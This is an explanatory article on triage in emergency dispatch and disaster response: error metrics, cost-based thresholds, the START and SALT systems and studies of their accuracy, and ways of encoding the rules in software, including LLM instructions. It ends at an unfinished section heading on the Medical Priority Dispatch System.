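# Encoding triage rules in AI tools for emergency dispatch and disaster response

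## What triage is and how its errors are counted

Triage is sorting people by how urgently they need help, or by how much they would benefit from it, when there is not enough help for everyone at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and traders used it for wool and coffee beans before doctors used it for patients. Emergency departments, armies, ambulance services and disaster teams all practise triage, mostly by written rules. Software now does part of the work. Some systems analyse emergency calls, some estimate how likely a waiting patient is to need urgent care, and some choose among casualties in simulated disasters. Each needs a rule that a machine can apply, so its designers must settle matters that a paper protocol can leave to the person using it.

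In *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, Iserson and Moskop (2007) use "triage" only for situations that meet three conditions. Care is scarce, whether mildly, as in a busy waiting room, or severely. A health worker assesses each patient, usually in a brief examination. That worker follows an established plan, typically an algorithm or a set of criteria. Iserson and Moskop distinguish triage from triage planning, which means drawing up the plan and choosing to adopt it. Anyone who builds a dispatch tool is doing triage planning, because they make much of the choice about who will wait before a call comes in.

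Triage works differently in emergency call centres and at disaster scenes. A call-taker cannot see the patient and must decide whether to send an ambulance, which kind, and how fast, based on what a caller, often a relative or a passer-by, reports over the telephone. Strictly speaking, this falls outside Iserson and Moskop's definition of triage, which assumes a face-to-face encounter, but it still involves scarce resources and a plan for allocating them. At a mass-casualty incident, where more people are injured than the responders present can treat at once, a medic can look at each casualty, but only briefly. Medics sort casualties into categories, which may include "expectant", for those unlikely to survive with the resources at hand. Formal sorting also reaches fewer people than the plans assume. Iserson and Moskop cite a review of disasters in the United States which found that most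 casualties never went through triage outside a hospital, because bystanders found them and took them straight there.

### From the worst wounded to the greatest number

Military surgeons wrote the first formal triage rules. Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's army, saw that wounded men often waited 24 to 36 hours for treatment, and organised horse-drawn "flying ambulances" to collect them during the battle. At its best, the system reduced the delay to about one hour, according to Turner and Shah (2024) in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*. Larrey's rule was to treat the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction", while the less badly hurt waited. In practice he could not spend time on men who had no chance of survival, as Pearce notes in *Historical developments in casualty evacuation and triage*, although the rule as stated considered only need.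 Later surgeons wrote that exception into the rule. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed giving priority to those who needed immediate treatment and were likely to benefit from it, and deferring both the lightly hurt and those who would probably die anyway. Nikolai Pirogov, a Russian surgeon who reached the Crimea in November 1854, sorted the wounded at Sebastopol into four groups. He left hopeless cases to nursing sisters and priests, sent urgent cases to surgery at once, postponed operations that could wait a day, and had the lightly injured treated and returned to their regiments.

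The word "triage" came into wide medical use during the First World War, and the rule changed again. Keen (1917), in *The treatment of war wounds*, described a hospital of 300 or 400 beds that suddenly receives a thousand cases or more. A man in urgent need might have to wait if his operation would take long, since in the same time the surgeons could care for a dozen others almost as badly off. Surgeons were to choose by "the greatest good of the greatest number". Iserson and Moskop explain that this goes beyond Wilson's position because surgeons may now let a patient die whom they could have saved, in order to save others. The principle does not define "good", and other planners in the same war put the lightly wounded first because they could soon fight again. In 1943 American military physicians in North Africa used their first scarce shipment of penicillin on soldiers with gonorrhoea,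 who would be fit for duty quickly, rather than on soldiers with infected wounds, whom Larrey would have treated first.

### Counting the errors

Any triage rule will miss some emergencies and flag some calls that are not emergencies. In an invented example, a call centre takes 1,000 calls and a rule flags some of them for an immediate ambulance. Reviewers later establish which callers had a true emergency.

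| | True emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the rule flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged, here 630 of 900, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged calls that are true emergencies, here 90 of 360, or 25%. The ten unflagged emergencies were under-triaged, meaning the patients got a lower priority than their condition warranted. The 270 flagged non-emergencies were over-triaged, meaning they got a higher priority than warranted. Over-triage uses up ambulances that others may need.

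Positive predictive value shifts with the mix of calls even when the rule stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 calls were emergencies, a rule with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 9 of them and 297 other calls, and its positive predictive value would drop from 25% to about 3%. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the criteria American ambulance crews use to decide whether an injured patient should go to a trauma centre, a hospital equipped for severe injuries. The previous panel, in 2011, accepted a new criterion if its positive predictive value reached 20%. Because that figure depends on how common serious injury was in each study, the new panel turned to measures that do not, including the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. A criterion with a ratio of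 2 or more could enter the guideline. The invented rule has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so a true emergency is three times as likely to be flagged as a non-emergency.

Different people calculate rates of under-triage and over-triage by dividing by different totals. Newgard and colleagues define under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients whom the process misses, and over-triage as the percentage of less injured patients whom crews take to a trauma centre unnecessarily. On the invented numbers, that gives 10 of 100 (10%) and 270 of 900 (30%). The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) gives hospitals another calculation for checking when they call out the full trauma team. Over-triage is needless call-outs divided by all call-outs, and under-triage is missed patients divided by all patients for whom the hospital did not call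 the full team. The same numbers then give over-triage of 75% and under-triage of 1.6%.

Real data show gaps this wide. In a Swedish evaluation of criteria for calling out trauma teams, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team under the old criteria. The under-triage rate is 4.8% if those 50 are divided by the 1,037 patients who did not get the full team, and 53.8% if they are divided by the 93 severely injured patients. The second rate estimates a severely injured person's chance of being missed. The first can be low simply because a hospital sees many people with minor injuries.

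### Why the targets are unequal

The American College of Surgeons asks for under-triage below 5%. It tolerates much more over-triage, but sources differ on how much. Newgard and colleagues give the targets for trauma systems as at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage, while Cohen, Fullerton and colleagues (2014), in *Trauma System Overtriage*, cite a College recommendation to keep over-triage below 50%. By Newgard and colleagues' definitions, the rule in the table misses the 5% target for under-triage and meets the 35% target for over-triage. Applying the College's hospital calculation to the same 1,000 patients reverses both results.

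The College treats the two errors unequally because they do different harm. A severely injured patient who goes to the wrong hospital may die or suffer lasting damage because definitive care comes late. A lightly injured patient who goes to a trauma centre suffers little medical harm, though the system bears the expense. The College makes an exception for disasters and mass-casualty events, where over-triage can itself worsen care and survival and planners should keep it to a minimum. The ranking of the errors therefore depends on spare capacity, and a tool tuned for ordinary days will rank them wrongly in a disaster.

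The reasoning supports a low ceiling for under-triage better than it supports the specific figure of 5%. *The magic number* (Jammula, Bradburn and colleagues, 2018) notes that the College's trauma committee gives limited rationale for that figure. Actual under-triage is also well above the target. The systematic review behind the 2021 guideline found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31% across all ages, and non-trauma centres treat about half of seriously injured older adults in the United States. New rules reduce under-triage, but the improvement may not last. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026), a study of 281,268 injured patients in a large regional trauma system, found that under-triage fell by 15.2% when updated guidelines came in, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years.

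### From costs to a threshold

Targets describe how a rule performs over many patients, but a dispatcher or program has to decide about one patient at a time. If a model estimates the probability *p* that a call is a true emergency, the service needs a decision threshold, the probability above which it sends help. The threshold follows from how bad it is to miss a true emergency compared with sending help when it isn't needed.

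Let C_over be the cost of sending an ambulance to someone who does not need it, and C_under the cost of failing to send one to someone who does. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the service sends help, it goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over. If it does not, the expected cost is *p* × C_under. Sending is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_over < *p* × C_under,

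which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

Pauker and Kassirer brought this kind of reasoning into medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing, and the other between testing and treating without testing. In a call centre, the equivalent of a test is asking a further question or calling back. In machine learning, the usual reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), whose general principle is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost.

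Suppose a service regards a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a needless trip. The threshold for sending an ambulance is then 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05, or 5%. For a caller with an 8% estimated probability of an emergency, sending an ambulance has an expected loss of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 and not sending one has an expected loss of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52, so the service sends one. For a caller at 3%, the figures are 0.97 and 0.57, so it doesn't send one. If the service judged a miss only four times as bad as a needless trip, the threshold would be 20% and neither caller would get an ambulance, even though the model's estimates would be the same.

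The relative harm of the two errors also determines which of two rules is better. The rule in the table makes 270 needless dispatches and misses 10 emergencies. Suppose a stricter rule makes 90 needless dispatches and misses 30 emergencies. If a missed emergency counts as much as 19 needless dispatches, the original rule totals 270 + 190 = 460 and the stricter rule 90 + 570 = 660, so the original is better. If it counts as much as 4, the totals are 310 and 210, and the stricter rule is better. Designers who have no trustworthy formula can try many thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest weighted total. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this method alongside the formula.

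The calculation also works in reverse. A service that sends help whenever the chance of an emergency is 10% or more is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a needless trip, even if no one there has said so. The College's percentages do not give such a ratio, because 5% and 35% are shares of different groups of patients. They do not imply that a miss is seven times as bad as a needless trip.

The formula relies on the probabilities being right. *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that the model must be calibrated, meaning that about 8 in 100 calls with an estimate of 8% turn out to be emergencies. Many models produce scores that rank patients sensibly but are not probabilities. If a score doubled every true probability, the ranking would stay the same, but a caller with a true risk of 3% would score 6% and be sent an ambulance under a 5% threshold.

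### When the ambulances run out

A fixed threshold assumes that C_over is fixed, but in dispatch it depends on how many ambulances are free. A needless trip wastes fuel and crew time when ten ambulances are idle, but when it takes the last one, the next caller may die. Suppose three ambulances are free and five callers are waiting, with estimated probabilities of 60%, 40%, 25%, 12% and 8%. All five exceed the 5% threshold, so the service can't use it to choose among them and has to rank them and work down the list. If it serves the three most probable emergencies, the effective threshold rises to between 12% and 25%, and it will change again when a crew comes free. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) addresses this problem by adjusting the cost-based threshold to the resources available.

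Ranking callers by probability alone makes sense only if all misses are equally bad. If one caller has a 12% chance of cardiac arrest, where a miss counts as a loss of 100, and another has a 60% chance of a broken hip, where a delay counts as a loss of 5, the expected losses from waiting are 12 and 3, so the first caller should get help first. The order also depends on how long each case takes. Keen's surgeons let an urgent case wait because it would have occupied the table for as long as a dozen others, in effect ranking patients by benefit per hour of care. A dispatcher deciding whether to send the last ambulance on a long journey faces the same choice, made harder because some of the patients who would have to wait have not called yet.

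### Three ways to write the rule down

Value specification means stating what a decision should aim at and how to weigh competing aims, in a form a machine can apply. In triage, these values lie in the categories, the thresholds, the labels a model learns from, and the order of service. How visible they are depends on how the designers encode the rule.

The oldest way to encode triage rules is as a list of hand-written steps. The American field triage guideline is one such list: if a patient cannot follow commands, has a heart rate higher than their systolic blood pressure, or meets any of several other criteria in a red box, the crew should head for a high-level trauma centre. Programmers can turn such a list into software almost line by line. Anyone can inspect its categories and cut-offs and ask, for example, why a systolic blood pressure below 110 counts as high-risk at 65 but not at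 64. The reasons are partly statistical and partly practical. Newgard and colleagues' panel replaced a coma score that crews had to add up with the test of following commands, because crews wanted something simpler and the loss of accuracy was small. A single criterion can be weak; comparing heart rate with blood pressure catches only 37% of seriously injured patients, at a specificity of 85%. But a patient needs to meet only one criterion, so the whole list catches many more, and each criterion the panel adds increases sensitivity but also causes some over-triage.

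A second method is to learn a score from records. Developers collect past cases, choose an outcome for the model to predict, and fit a formula that turns a new patient's details into a probability or a rank. They then set a threshold or sort the queue. The cost ratio is explicit if the developers derive the threshold from it and hidden otherwise. The choice of outcome, or label, is a less obvious value judgement. Newgard and colleagues found that researchers have variously defined "serious injury" by a score for anatomical damage, the use of critical resources such as blood transfusion or certain operations, death in hospital, or a combination of these. A patient with a severe haemorrhage whom surgeons save counts as a serious case if the label is transfusion but not if it is death, so a model trained on deaths would learn to give less weight to the patients whom fast treatment saves. Recorded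 outcomes of this kind are often proxy labels, meaning that they stand in for the need that the developers would measure if they could.

The newest method is to give written instructions to a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can follow ordinary language. The planner includes the protocol in the instructions, and the model reads a call transcript or a description of a casualty and assigns a category, often with reasons. The planner doesn't have to write a numerical threshold. An instruction such as "if in doubt, choose the higher category" shows which of the two errors the planner prefers, but not by how much. The planner can find out how strongly the instruction affects the output only by running the model on many cases with known answers and filling in a table like the one above. Where the protocol leaves a gap, the output depends on what the model learned in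 training, so a value that no planner chose may decide the case. The planner can change a rule just by writing a new sentence, but has to test the model again to find out what effect it had.

Order of service is the easiest of these choices to make by accident. American emergency departments typically take the most urgent patients first and the rest in order of arrival, so waiting time counts within a broad category. The London Foundling Hospital once drew lots to decide which children its doctors would see, and its founder, Thomas Coram, objected that a ballot did not test the merits of each case. A program that sorts callers by estimated risk will almost never produce a tie. Unless its designers have decided how much a wait should count, it will put a caller at 21.3% ahead of one at 20.9% who has waited twenty minutes longer. The difference between those estimates may be well within the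 model's error.

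## START and SALT: sorting the injured at a disaster

Staff of Hoag Hospital and the fire department in Newport Beach, California, wrote START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) in 1983. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, they designed it for rescuers with basic first-aid skills, and it is now the most widely used triage system for mass-casualty incidents in the United States. In a 2008 survey, 34 of the 40 states that replied either required START (or JumpSTART, its version for children) or reported that local crews used it more than any other system. The figure comes from *National Implementation of the Model Uniform Core Criteria* (2014), a report by FICEMS, the federal committee that coordinates emergency medical services.

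### START step by step

The responder first tells everyone who can walk to move to a chosen spot. Those who go are "minor" and get green tags. The responder then visits the remaining casualties one by one and makes up to four checks in a fixed order:

1. Is the casualty breathing? If not, the responder tilts the head to open the airway. A casualty who still does not breathe is "deceased" (black). One who starts breathing is "immediate" (red).
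2. Is the casualty taking more than 30 breaths a minute? If so, the category is immediate.
3. Is blood reaching the limbs? If there is no pulse at the wrist, the category is immediate, and the responder controls any bleeding.
4. Can the casualty follow a simple command, such as squeezing a hand? If not, the category is immediate.

Anyone who passes all four checks is "delayed" (yellow). The responder stops at the first check that settles the category, attaches the tag and moves on.

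Iowa VOAD, a coalition of disaster-relief groups, shortens the cut-offs to "30, 2, can do" in its *START Flowchart Cards* (2022). The 2 comes from the original third check, in which the responder pressed on the skin and saw whether its colour took more than two seconds to return. In 1996 Benson and colleagues replaced this with a wrist-pulse test and reported better accuracy, especially in the cold, according to *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US government page. The Iowa cards allow either test.

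Suppose a bus has overturned. A man whose belly struck a seat walks to the meeting point, holding his side. He gets a green tag, and nobody examines him for now. A woman with a broken thigh cannot walk, but she takes 24 breaths a minute, has a wrist pulse and squeezes the responder's hand when told to, so she gets a yellow tag. A man with an open skull fracture starts breathing only when the responder tilts his head, so he gets a red tag.

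A casualty's START category does not depend on how many ambulances there are. The man with the skull fracture is red whether he is the only such casualty or one of fifty, and if there are ten red casualties and two ambulances, START does not rank the ten. Benson and colleagues' revision added a second stage, SAVE, for judging who can survive when help stays scarce.

### SALT and the expectant category

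Crews from several areas often attend the same disaster, and they may have learned different rules. In 2006 the National Association of EMS Physicians, with federal funding, convened a panel to find one system that the whole country could use. According to *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008), the panel found nine existing systems, gave each to at least two reviewers, and compared them on a grid covering such matters as tag colours, training costs and the point at which a responder declares a casualty dead. The members concluded that no system had enough evidence to become a national standard. CareFlight, an Australian rule, had the best support, but only from emergency department patients who had not been in a disaster. So the panel took components from the grid, discussed each one until the members agreed, and assembled a new system called SALT. They relied on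 their own opinion where there was no published evidence to use.

SALT also begins with voice commands, but the responder uses them to decide whom to examine first, not to assign tags. People who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding, come first, followed by those who can wave or move with purpose, then those who can walk. Before choosing a category, the responder gives any quick lifesaving treatment the casualty needs: stopping major bleeding, opening the airway, giving a child two rescue breaths, releasing trapped air from the chest, or injecting an antidote. A casualty who is still not breathing is classed as dead. For everyone else, the responder checks whether the person obeys commands, has a pulse in a limb, breathes without distress and has any major bleeding under control. Those who pass every check are "minimal" if their injuries are minor and "delayed"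 if not.

Responders ask one more question about casualties who fail any check. In Sacramento County Emergency Medical Services' *SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving Interventions, Triage/Treatment)* (2024), a protocol that took effect in May 2026, the question is "Likely to survive given current resources?" Casualties are classed as immediate if the answer is yes and expectant if it is no. The panel chose a grey tag for expectant casualties.

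On the overturned bus, the woman is delayed under both systems. Under SALT, the man with the injured belly is examined, though late, and becomes delayed if the responder suspects more than a minor injury. The category of the man with the skull fracture depends on the resources available. Lerner and colleagues point out that having four ambulances for 30 victims is a different problem from having 16. With 16, he is probably immediate, but with four he may be expectant, and the crews go to people they have a better chance of saving. The panel defended this on the same ground as Keen's surgeons in 1917, that it does the most good for the greatest number. It also wanted responders to re-examine expectant casualties often and change their tags as help arrived. A first responder who did not feel able to make the judgement could tag such people as immediate until someone better trained came.

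The panel gave no figure for "likely" and no method for counting resources. An experienced medic can fill that gap at the scene. Anyone who programs SALT has to supply a survival probability and a way of counting ambulances and operating theatres, or else leave the question to a person. (The Sacco method, a proprietary scoring system that the panel also reviewed, does calculate priorities from casualties' condition and the resources available.)

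SALT did not replace START. A second working group, convened in 2009, drew up 24 criteria that any mass-casualty triage system should meet, so that areas could keep their own systems and still work together. SALT met all 24, and other systems already used 15 of them. FICEMS recommended that states adopt the criteria, while acknowledging that most of them rested on indirect evidence or consensus and that no one had shown that patients did better under them.

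### START after a train crash

On 23 April 2002 a freight train and a commuter train carrying 262 people collided head-on in Placentia, California, and paramedics used START to sort the injured. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) later traced 148 of the patients through 14 hospitals for *Does START triage work?*, the first study to compare the tags assigned under a triage rule with the outcomes of all the victims assessed after a real disaster.

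They set the criteria for the correct tag in advance. The correct tag was red if, at the scene or within six hours of reaching hospital, the patient met one of the modified Baxt criteria, a list of urgent treatments such as blood transfusion, help with breathing, or an operation on something other than bones. It was yellow if the patient met none of these but stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours, and green for everyone else.

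| Tag at the scene | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

Only 66 of the 148 tags (45%) were right. Paramedics over-triaged 79 patients and under-triaged three. Those three all had injuries that needed a hospital stay but no resource-intensive treatment. Kahn and colleagues had hoped for sensitivity and specificity of at least 90% in every category, but no category reached both. Every truly red patient got a red tag, but there were only two, so the 95% confidence interval for the red tag's sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%.

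START did better at ranking patients by urgency. When two patients had different outcomes, the one with the worse outcome had the more urgent tag 81% of the time. Red patients also reached hospital sooner, a median of 1.3 hours after the crash, compared with about 2.3 hours for the others. START's errors came mostly from its cutoffs between categories, which put many lightly injured people in yellow and red.

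Some of the errors may have come from how paramedics used START. Kahn and colleagues could not separate faults in START from faults in its use, but hospital and ambulance records showed that seven people with yellow or red tags had been walking at the scene, so they should have had green tags under START. Another 22 people with minor outcomes had yellow or red tags after crews put them on backboards, apparently because the crews then counted them as unable to walk. Even if all 29 had received green tags, at most 95 of the 148 people (64%) would have had the right tag. Conditions were also unusually good, because a county disaster drill was due to start an hour later within two miles of the crash, and its participants went straight to the scene.

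Responders score much higher in exercises. In a New York fire department drill without refresher training, they chose the correct START category about 78% of the time. Lerner and colleagues cite a written test on which 109 responders averaged 55% before a two-hour class and 75% after it. Liao, Chang and Huang reported in 2026 that doctors, nurses and ambulance staff averaged 94% on 30 simulated patients, whose injuries were shown in AI-generated pictures, taking about 28 seconds per patient. Exercises measure whether responders give the tag that START prescribes, whereas Kahn and colleagues' study of Placentia measured whether the tag matched the patient's medical needs. A responder could apply START perfectly and still do badly on the second measure.

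Triage skill also fades after training. Dittmar and colleagues tested ambulance staff trained in another algorithm and found accuracy of 84% soon after training and 77% at least a year later, though far fewer people took the second test. Suda, Franke and colleagues (2025) include that result in *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review for the German trauma guideline. They screened 4,225 records, found 25 usable studies of mass-casualty care, and concluded that no triage algorithm was superior in every respect. Their main recommendation was to train staff in whichever verified system they use.

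### Why no one agrees on the right answer

Disasters are rare and unexpected, so researchers cannot plan a trial around one, and the people at the scene have more urgent work than keeping records. Kahn and colleagues needed permission from every hospital, found 14 patient charts missing or empty, and could not evaluate the black-tag category because only one person was in it.

A Taiwanese hospital had better records after an earthquake. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale* describes how researchers later applied START to the charts of 105 patients and compared the results with who was discharged from the emergency department. START correctly identified 82% of the patients who went home but only 55% of those who did not. The hospital's everyday triage scale did about as well overall.

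Most other evidence comes from trauma registries, which are databases of patients that hospitals treated after ordinary falls, assaults and road crashes. Researchers use the recorded breathing rate, pulse and other signs to work out which tag each rule would have given, then compare that tag with the patient's outcome. According to Lerner and colleagues, Garner and colleagues did this for 1,144 patients in 2001 and found that START had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86% for critical injury. The figures were 82% and 96% for CareFlight, and 45% and 89% for Triage Sieve, a British rule. Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents*, pooled registry studies and also found Triage Sieve less accurate than START and CareFlight.

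In a much larger comparison from 2013, summarised by Suda and colleagues, Cross and a co-author applied several rules to 530,695 patients and measured how well each predicted death. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, START, CareFlight and the New York fire department's rule all scored 0.85, and the Sacco method scored 0.88. Registry studies include far more patients than disasters can provide, but those patients arrived singly or in small groups, and the studies don't test how well responders apply the rules in disaster conditions, such as when they are tired or working in the dark.

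Researchers also disagree about the reference standard, the outcome used to decide whether a tag was right. The choice can greatly change the result, as it did for the Placentia crash. Two of the 148 patients were truly red by the modified Baxt criteria. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, used its own definitions and counted two dead and 22 seriously injured among 265 victims.

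Each standard has a weakness. Death is easy to record, but using it as the standard gives little weight to people saved by fast treatment. Many studies use the Injury Severity Score, which adds up anatomical damage, and treat 16 or more as critical. Kahn and colleagues rejected it because they saw no clear difference between the care needed at a score of 15 and at 16. They preferred a list of treatments because disaster planners need to know what resources patients will use. But the treatments a patient gets also depend on what the hospital has and what its doctors decide. None of these standards accounts for how many other people needed help at the same time, although SALT's expectant category depends on that number. Lerner and colleagues called for the profession to agree on what makes a triage decision correct, and Kahn and colleagues wanted a new standard that would combine the patient's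 condition, the outcome and the resources available.

Until there is one, accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare. At Placentia, START over-triaged 53% of patients and under-triaged 2%. When Bhalla and colleagues applied it to 100 trauma patients in 2015, it over-triaged 12% and under-triaged 33%, according to *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*. The two groups had different injuries and the researchers judged them differently, so the figures do not show that START tends toward either error.

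### Over-triage and deaths after bombings

The American College of Surgeons tolerates considerable over-triage on ordinary days but wants planners to minimize it in disasters. The best-known evidence for this distinction comes from bombings. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings*, reviewed 220 incidents and found that deaths among critically injured survivors rose with over-triage. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, re-examined the question using ten bombings, or groups of bombings, from 1969 to 1995.

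Frykberg defined over-triage as the share of people sent for immediate care who were not critically injured. It ranged from 8% after the Guildford pub bombings to 80% after the attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Critical mortality, the share of critically injured survivors who later died, ranged from zero in Guildford to 37% in Beirut. Across the ten events, the two rates were very strongly correlated (0.92). Frykberg attributed this to lightly injured people flooding the hospitals, so that staff took too long to find the few who were dying.

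That may well happen, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Several of the ten points rest on very few patients. One death among three critical patients at Cu Chi in Vietnam gives a critical mortality of 33%, and one among four at the Old Bailey in London gives 25%. Rates based on so few patients can mislead. At Placentia, over-triage by Frykberg's definition was 91%, since 20 of the 22 red patients were not critical, and critical mortality was 100%, since both critical patients died. One died on arrival and the other about six weeks later, and nothing in the study suggests that over-triage killed either.

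Isolation can also raise both rates at once. Beirut had no secure local hospital, so the military evacuated survivors to Cyprus, Italy and Germany. Frykberg acknowledged that in such places crews have to evacuate everyone, which counts as over-triage, and that the journey delays care for the critically injured. The building had also collapsed, which makes injuries worse.

Frykberg's over-triage rate is one minus the positive predictive value, so it rises when critical patients make up a smaller share of the survivors, even if the medics sort them just as well. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007) simulated a trauma system and found that more over-triage went with more deaths, fewer deaths or a mixture, depending on whether it came from a change in the medics' sensitivity or from a change in the number and share of critical patients.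 In every scenario, deaths depended more on the ratio of critical patients to staffed treatment places than on over-triage. An earlier simulation by Hirshberg and colleagues, which Frykberg cites, found no improvement in outcomes when over-triage fell from 50% to 25%.

Over-triage can plausibly cause deaths when hospitals are full, but these studies do not show how much over-triage it takes. A planner setting a disaster threshold would learn more from the number of free treatment places than from Frykberg's line.

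### Criticisms and replies

START and most similar rules rely on physiology: breathing, circulation and consciousness. All three can look normal in a person with a severe injury, like the man on the bus who walked away with an injured belly. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding from *Assessment of the Mass Casualty Triage during the November 2015 Paris Area Terrorist Attacks* (James, Yordanov and colleagues, 2021). Responders tended to under-triage people with penetrating wounds to the trunk and over-triage people with external bleeding that pressure could stop. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* adds that bleeding inside the trunk is the leading cause of preventable death among victims of mass shootings in the United States.

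Defenders of quick rules reasonably reply that the first sort isn't final. SALT's panel expected later responders to re-examine everyone and correct the tags, and it placed walking casualties last in the queue for examination so that someone would eventually look at them. Kahn and colleagues also argued that a rule accurate enough to catch nearly everything would be too complicated for a disaster scene. The walking test worked well at Placentia, where only three of the 58 people with green tags needed a longer hospital stay. But that crash produced few critical injuries, and a shooting would be a much harder test.

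START and JumpSTART have missed many seriously injured children. Lerner and colleagues report a study by Wallis and Carley of 3,461 children at a South African hospital, which defined serious injury as an Injury Severity Score above 15. JumpSTART identified 3.2% of the seriously injured children under eight, START identified 31.3% of the older ones, and CareFlight identified 48.4% across all ages. When Cicero and colleagues applied START and JumpSTART to 31,093 American children in 2021, using a different standard, the two together identified 54% of those who should have been red. Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021), in *Paediatric major incident triage*, found that a British military tool did best at predicting which children needed urgent surgery or resuscitation.

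The rules also work less well for older people. Suda and colleagues' review includes a registry comparison of 195,709 patients in which one military rule scored 0.73 for predicting death at ages 16 to 64 but 0.62 at 65 and over. One simple fix is to move older patients from green to yellow. When Cross and two co-authors tried this in 2015 for everyone over 75, START's score for predicting death rose slightly, from 0.846 to 0.858.

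Some of the responders' departures from START at Placentia look like mistakes, but others look like judgement. One patient tagged red was breathing exactly 30 times a minute, just short of the cut-off, but the breaths were laboured and shallow. Another had hit their head and had a history of brain surgery, which START does not consider. Both had minor outcomes, so the extra caution gained nothing in these cases. A program would apply the cut-off the same way every time, but it would not flag a patient who worried an experienced medic for a second check unless its designers had included a reason to do so.

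### Ten Second Triage

In Britain, the main argument for a new rule was that physiological checks take too much time. People with severe bleeding or a blocked airway may die within minutes, and the first to reach them are often police officers or firefighters. After the bombing of Manchester Arena in May 2017, John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, used the term "Care Gap" for the period before casualties receive any help. He concluded that triage there would have been much more efficient if everyone in the room where the bomb went off had known Ten Second Triage.

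An NHS England working group designed the tool for any emergency responder. Responders go by what they can see and hear, such as whether a casualty is walking, talking or breathing, and don't need to measure anything, even a pulse at the wrist. The flowchart prompts them to stop severe bleeding and open the airway as they go. The group also wanted to avoid declaring people dead too early. Inquests had raised the concern that existing tools label casualties who are not breathing as dead, with little time to consider whether treatment might work.

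Park and colleagues tested Ten Second Triage in a field exercise with 55 police, fire and ambulance staff. The scene had 37 casualties, mostly actors, and 11 of them needed life-saving treatment such as a tourniquet. In the first run, ten ambulance staff used the existing NHS Major Incident Triage Tool, which relies on physiology. They took 1,500 seconds to sort everyone, about 40 seconds per casualty, and the last of the 11 waited 1,377 seconds for treatment. In the seven runs with Ten Second Triage, sorting took 377 seconds on average, about 10 seconds per casualty, and the longest wait for treatment in each run ranged from 158 to 416 seconds. Police and firefighters were slightly faster than ambulance staff.

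Ten Second Triage was faster than the older tool but about as accurate. Responders chose the right category for 80.3% of casualties with Ten Second Triage and 79.3% with the older tool. They under-triaged 6.2% with Ten Second Triage and 5.4% with the older tool. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two tools had different answer keys. The researchers set the correct categories for the older tool from the vital signs they thought each injury would produce. For Ten Second Triage, they used the injury and how the actor presented. Some of the researchers had also helped develop Ten Second Triage.

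The time difference is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. Only one run used the older tool alone, and it came first, before anyone knew the scene. Users of the older tool had 15 minutes of training on it, while everyone had 30 minutes on Ten Second Triage. Two of the later runs had 20 responders instead of ten. All the responders arrived together, which seldom happens at a real incident. NHS England and the national councils of police and fire chiefs have endorsed Ten Second Triage for use by all the emergency services.

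Ten Second Triage can also come before a slower sort. In the last two runs, ambulance staff applied the older tool after Ten Second Triage and needed 960 seconds on average, down from 1,500. By then, casualties with severe bleeding or blocked airways had already had their first treatment, so measuring breathing and pulse no longer delayed that treatment.

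## The Medical Priority Dispatch System: sorting emergency calls by script

Unlike a medic using START or SALT, a call-taker can't see the casualty and has only the caller's words, so many ambulance services script the questions. The best-known script is the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS). Jeff Clawson, a physician who had worked as an emergency medical technician and as a dispatcher, began writing it in Salt Lake City in the late 1970s. The first version was a set of cards, one for each type of complaint, with questions to ask, instructions to give the caller and a priority for the call. It is now usually software, and its English users call it AMPDS. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (the Academy) maintains the content.

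Clawson wanted to replace the habit of sending a full response to every call. After the system's first full year, a third of the Salt Lake City Fire Department's calls no longer needed a fire engine, according to *Determinant Codes Versus Response* (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001), an extract from the system's textbook.

### From the first question to the code

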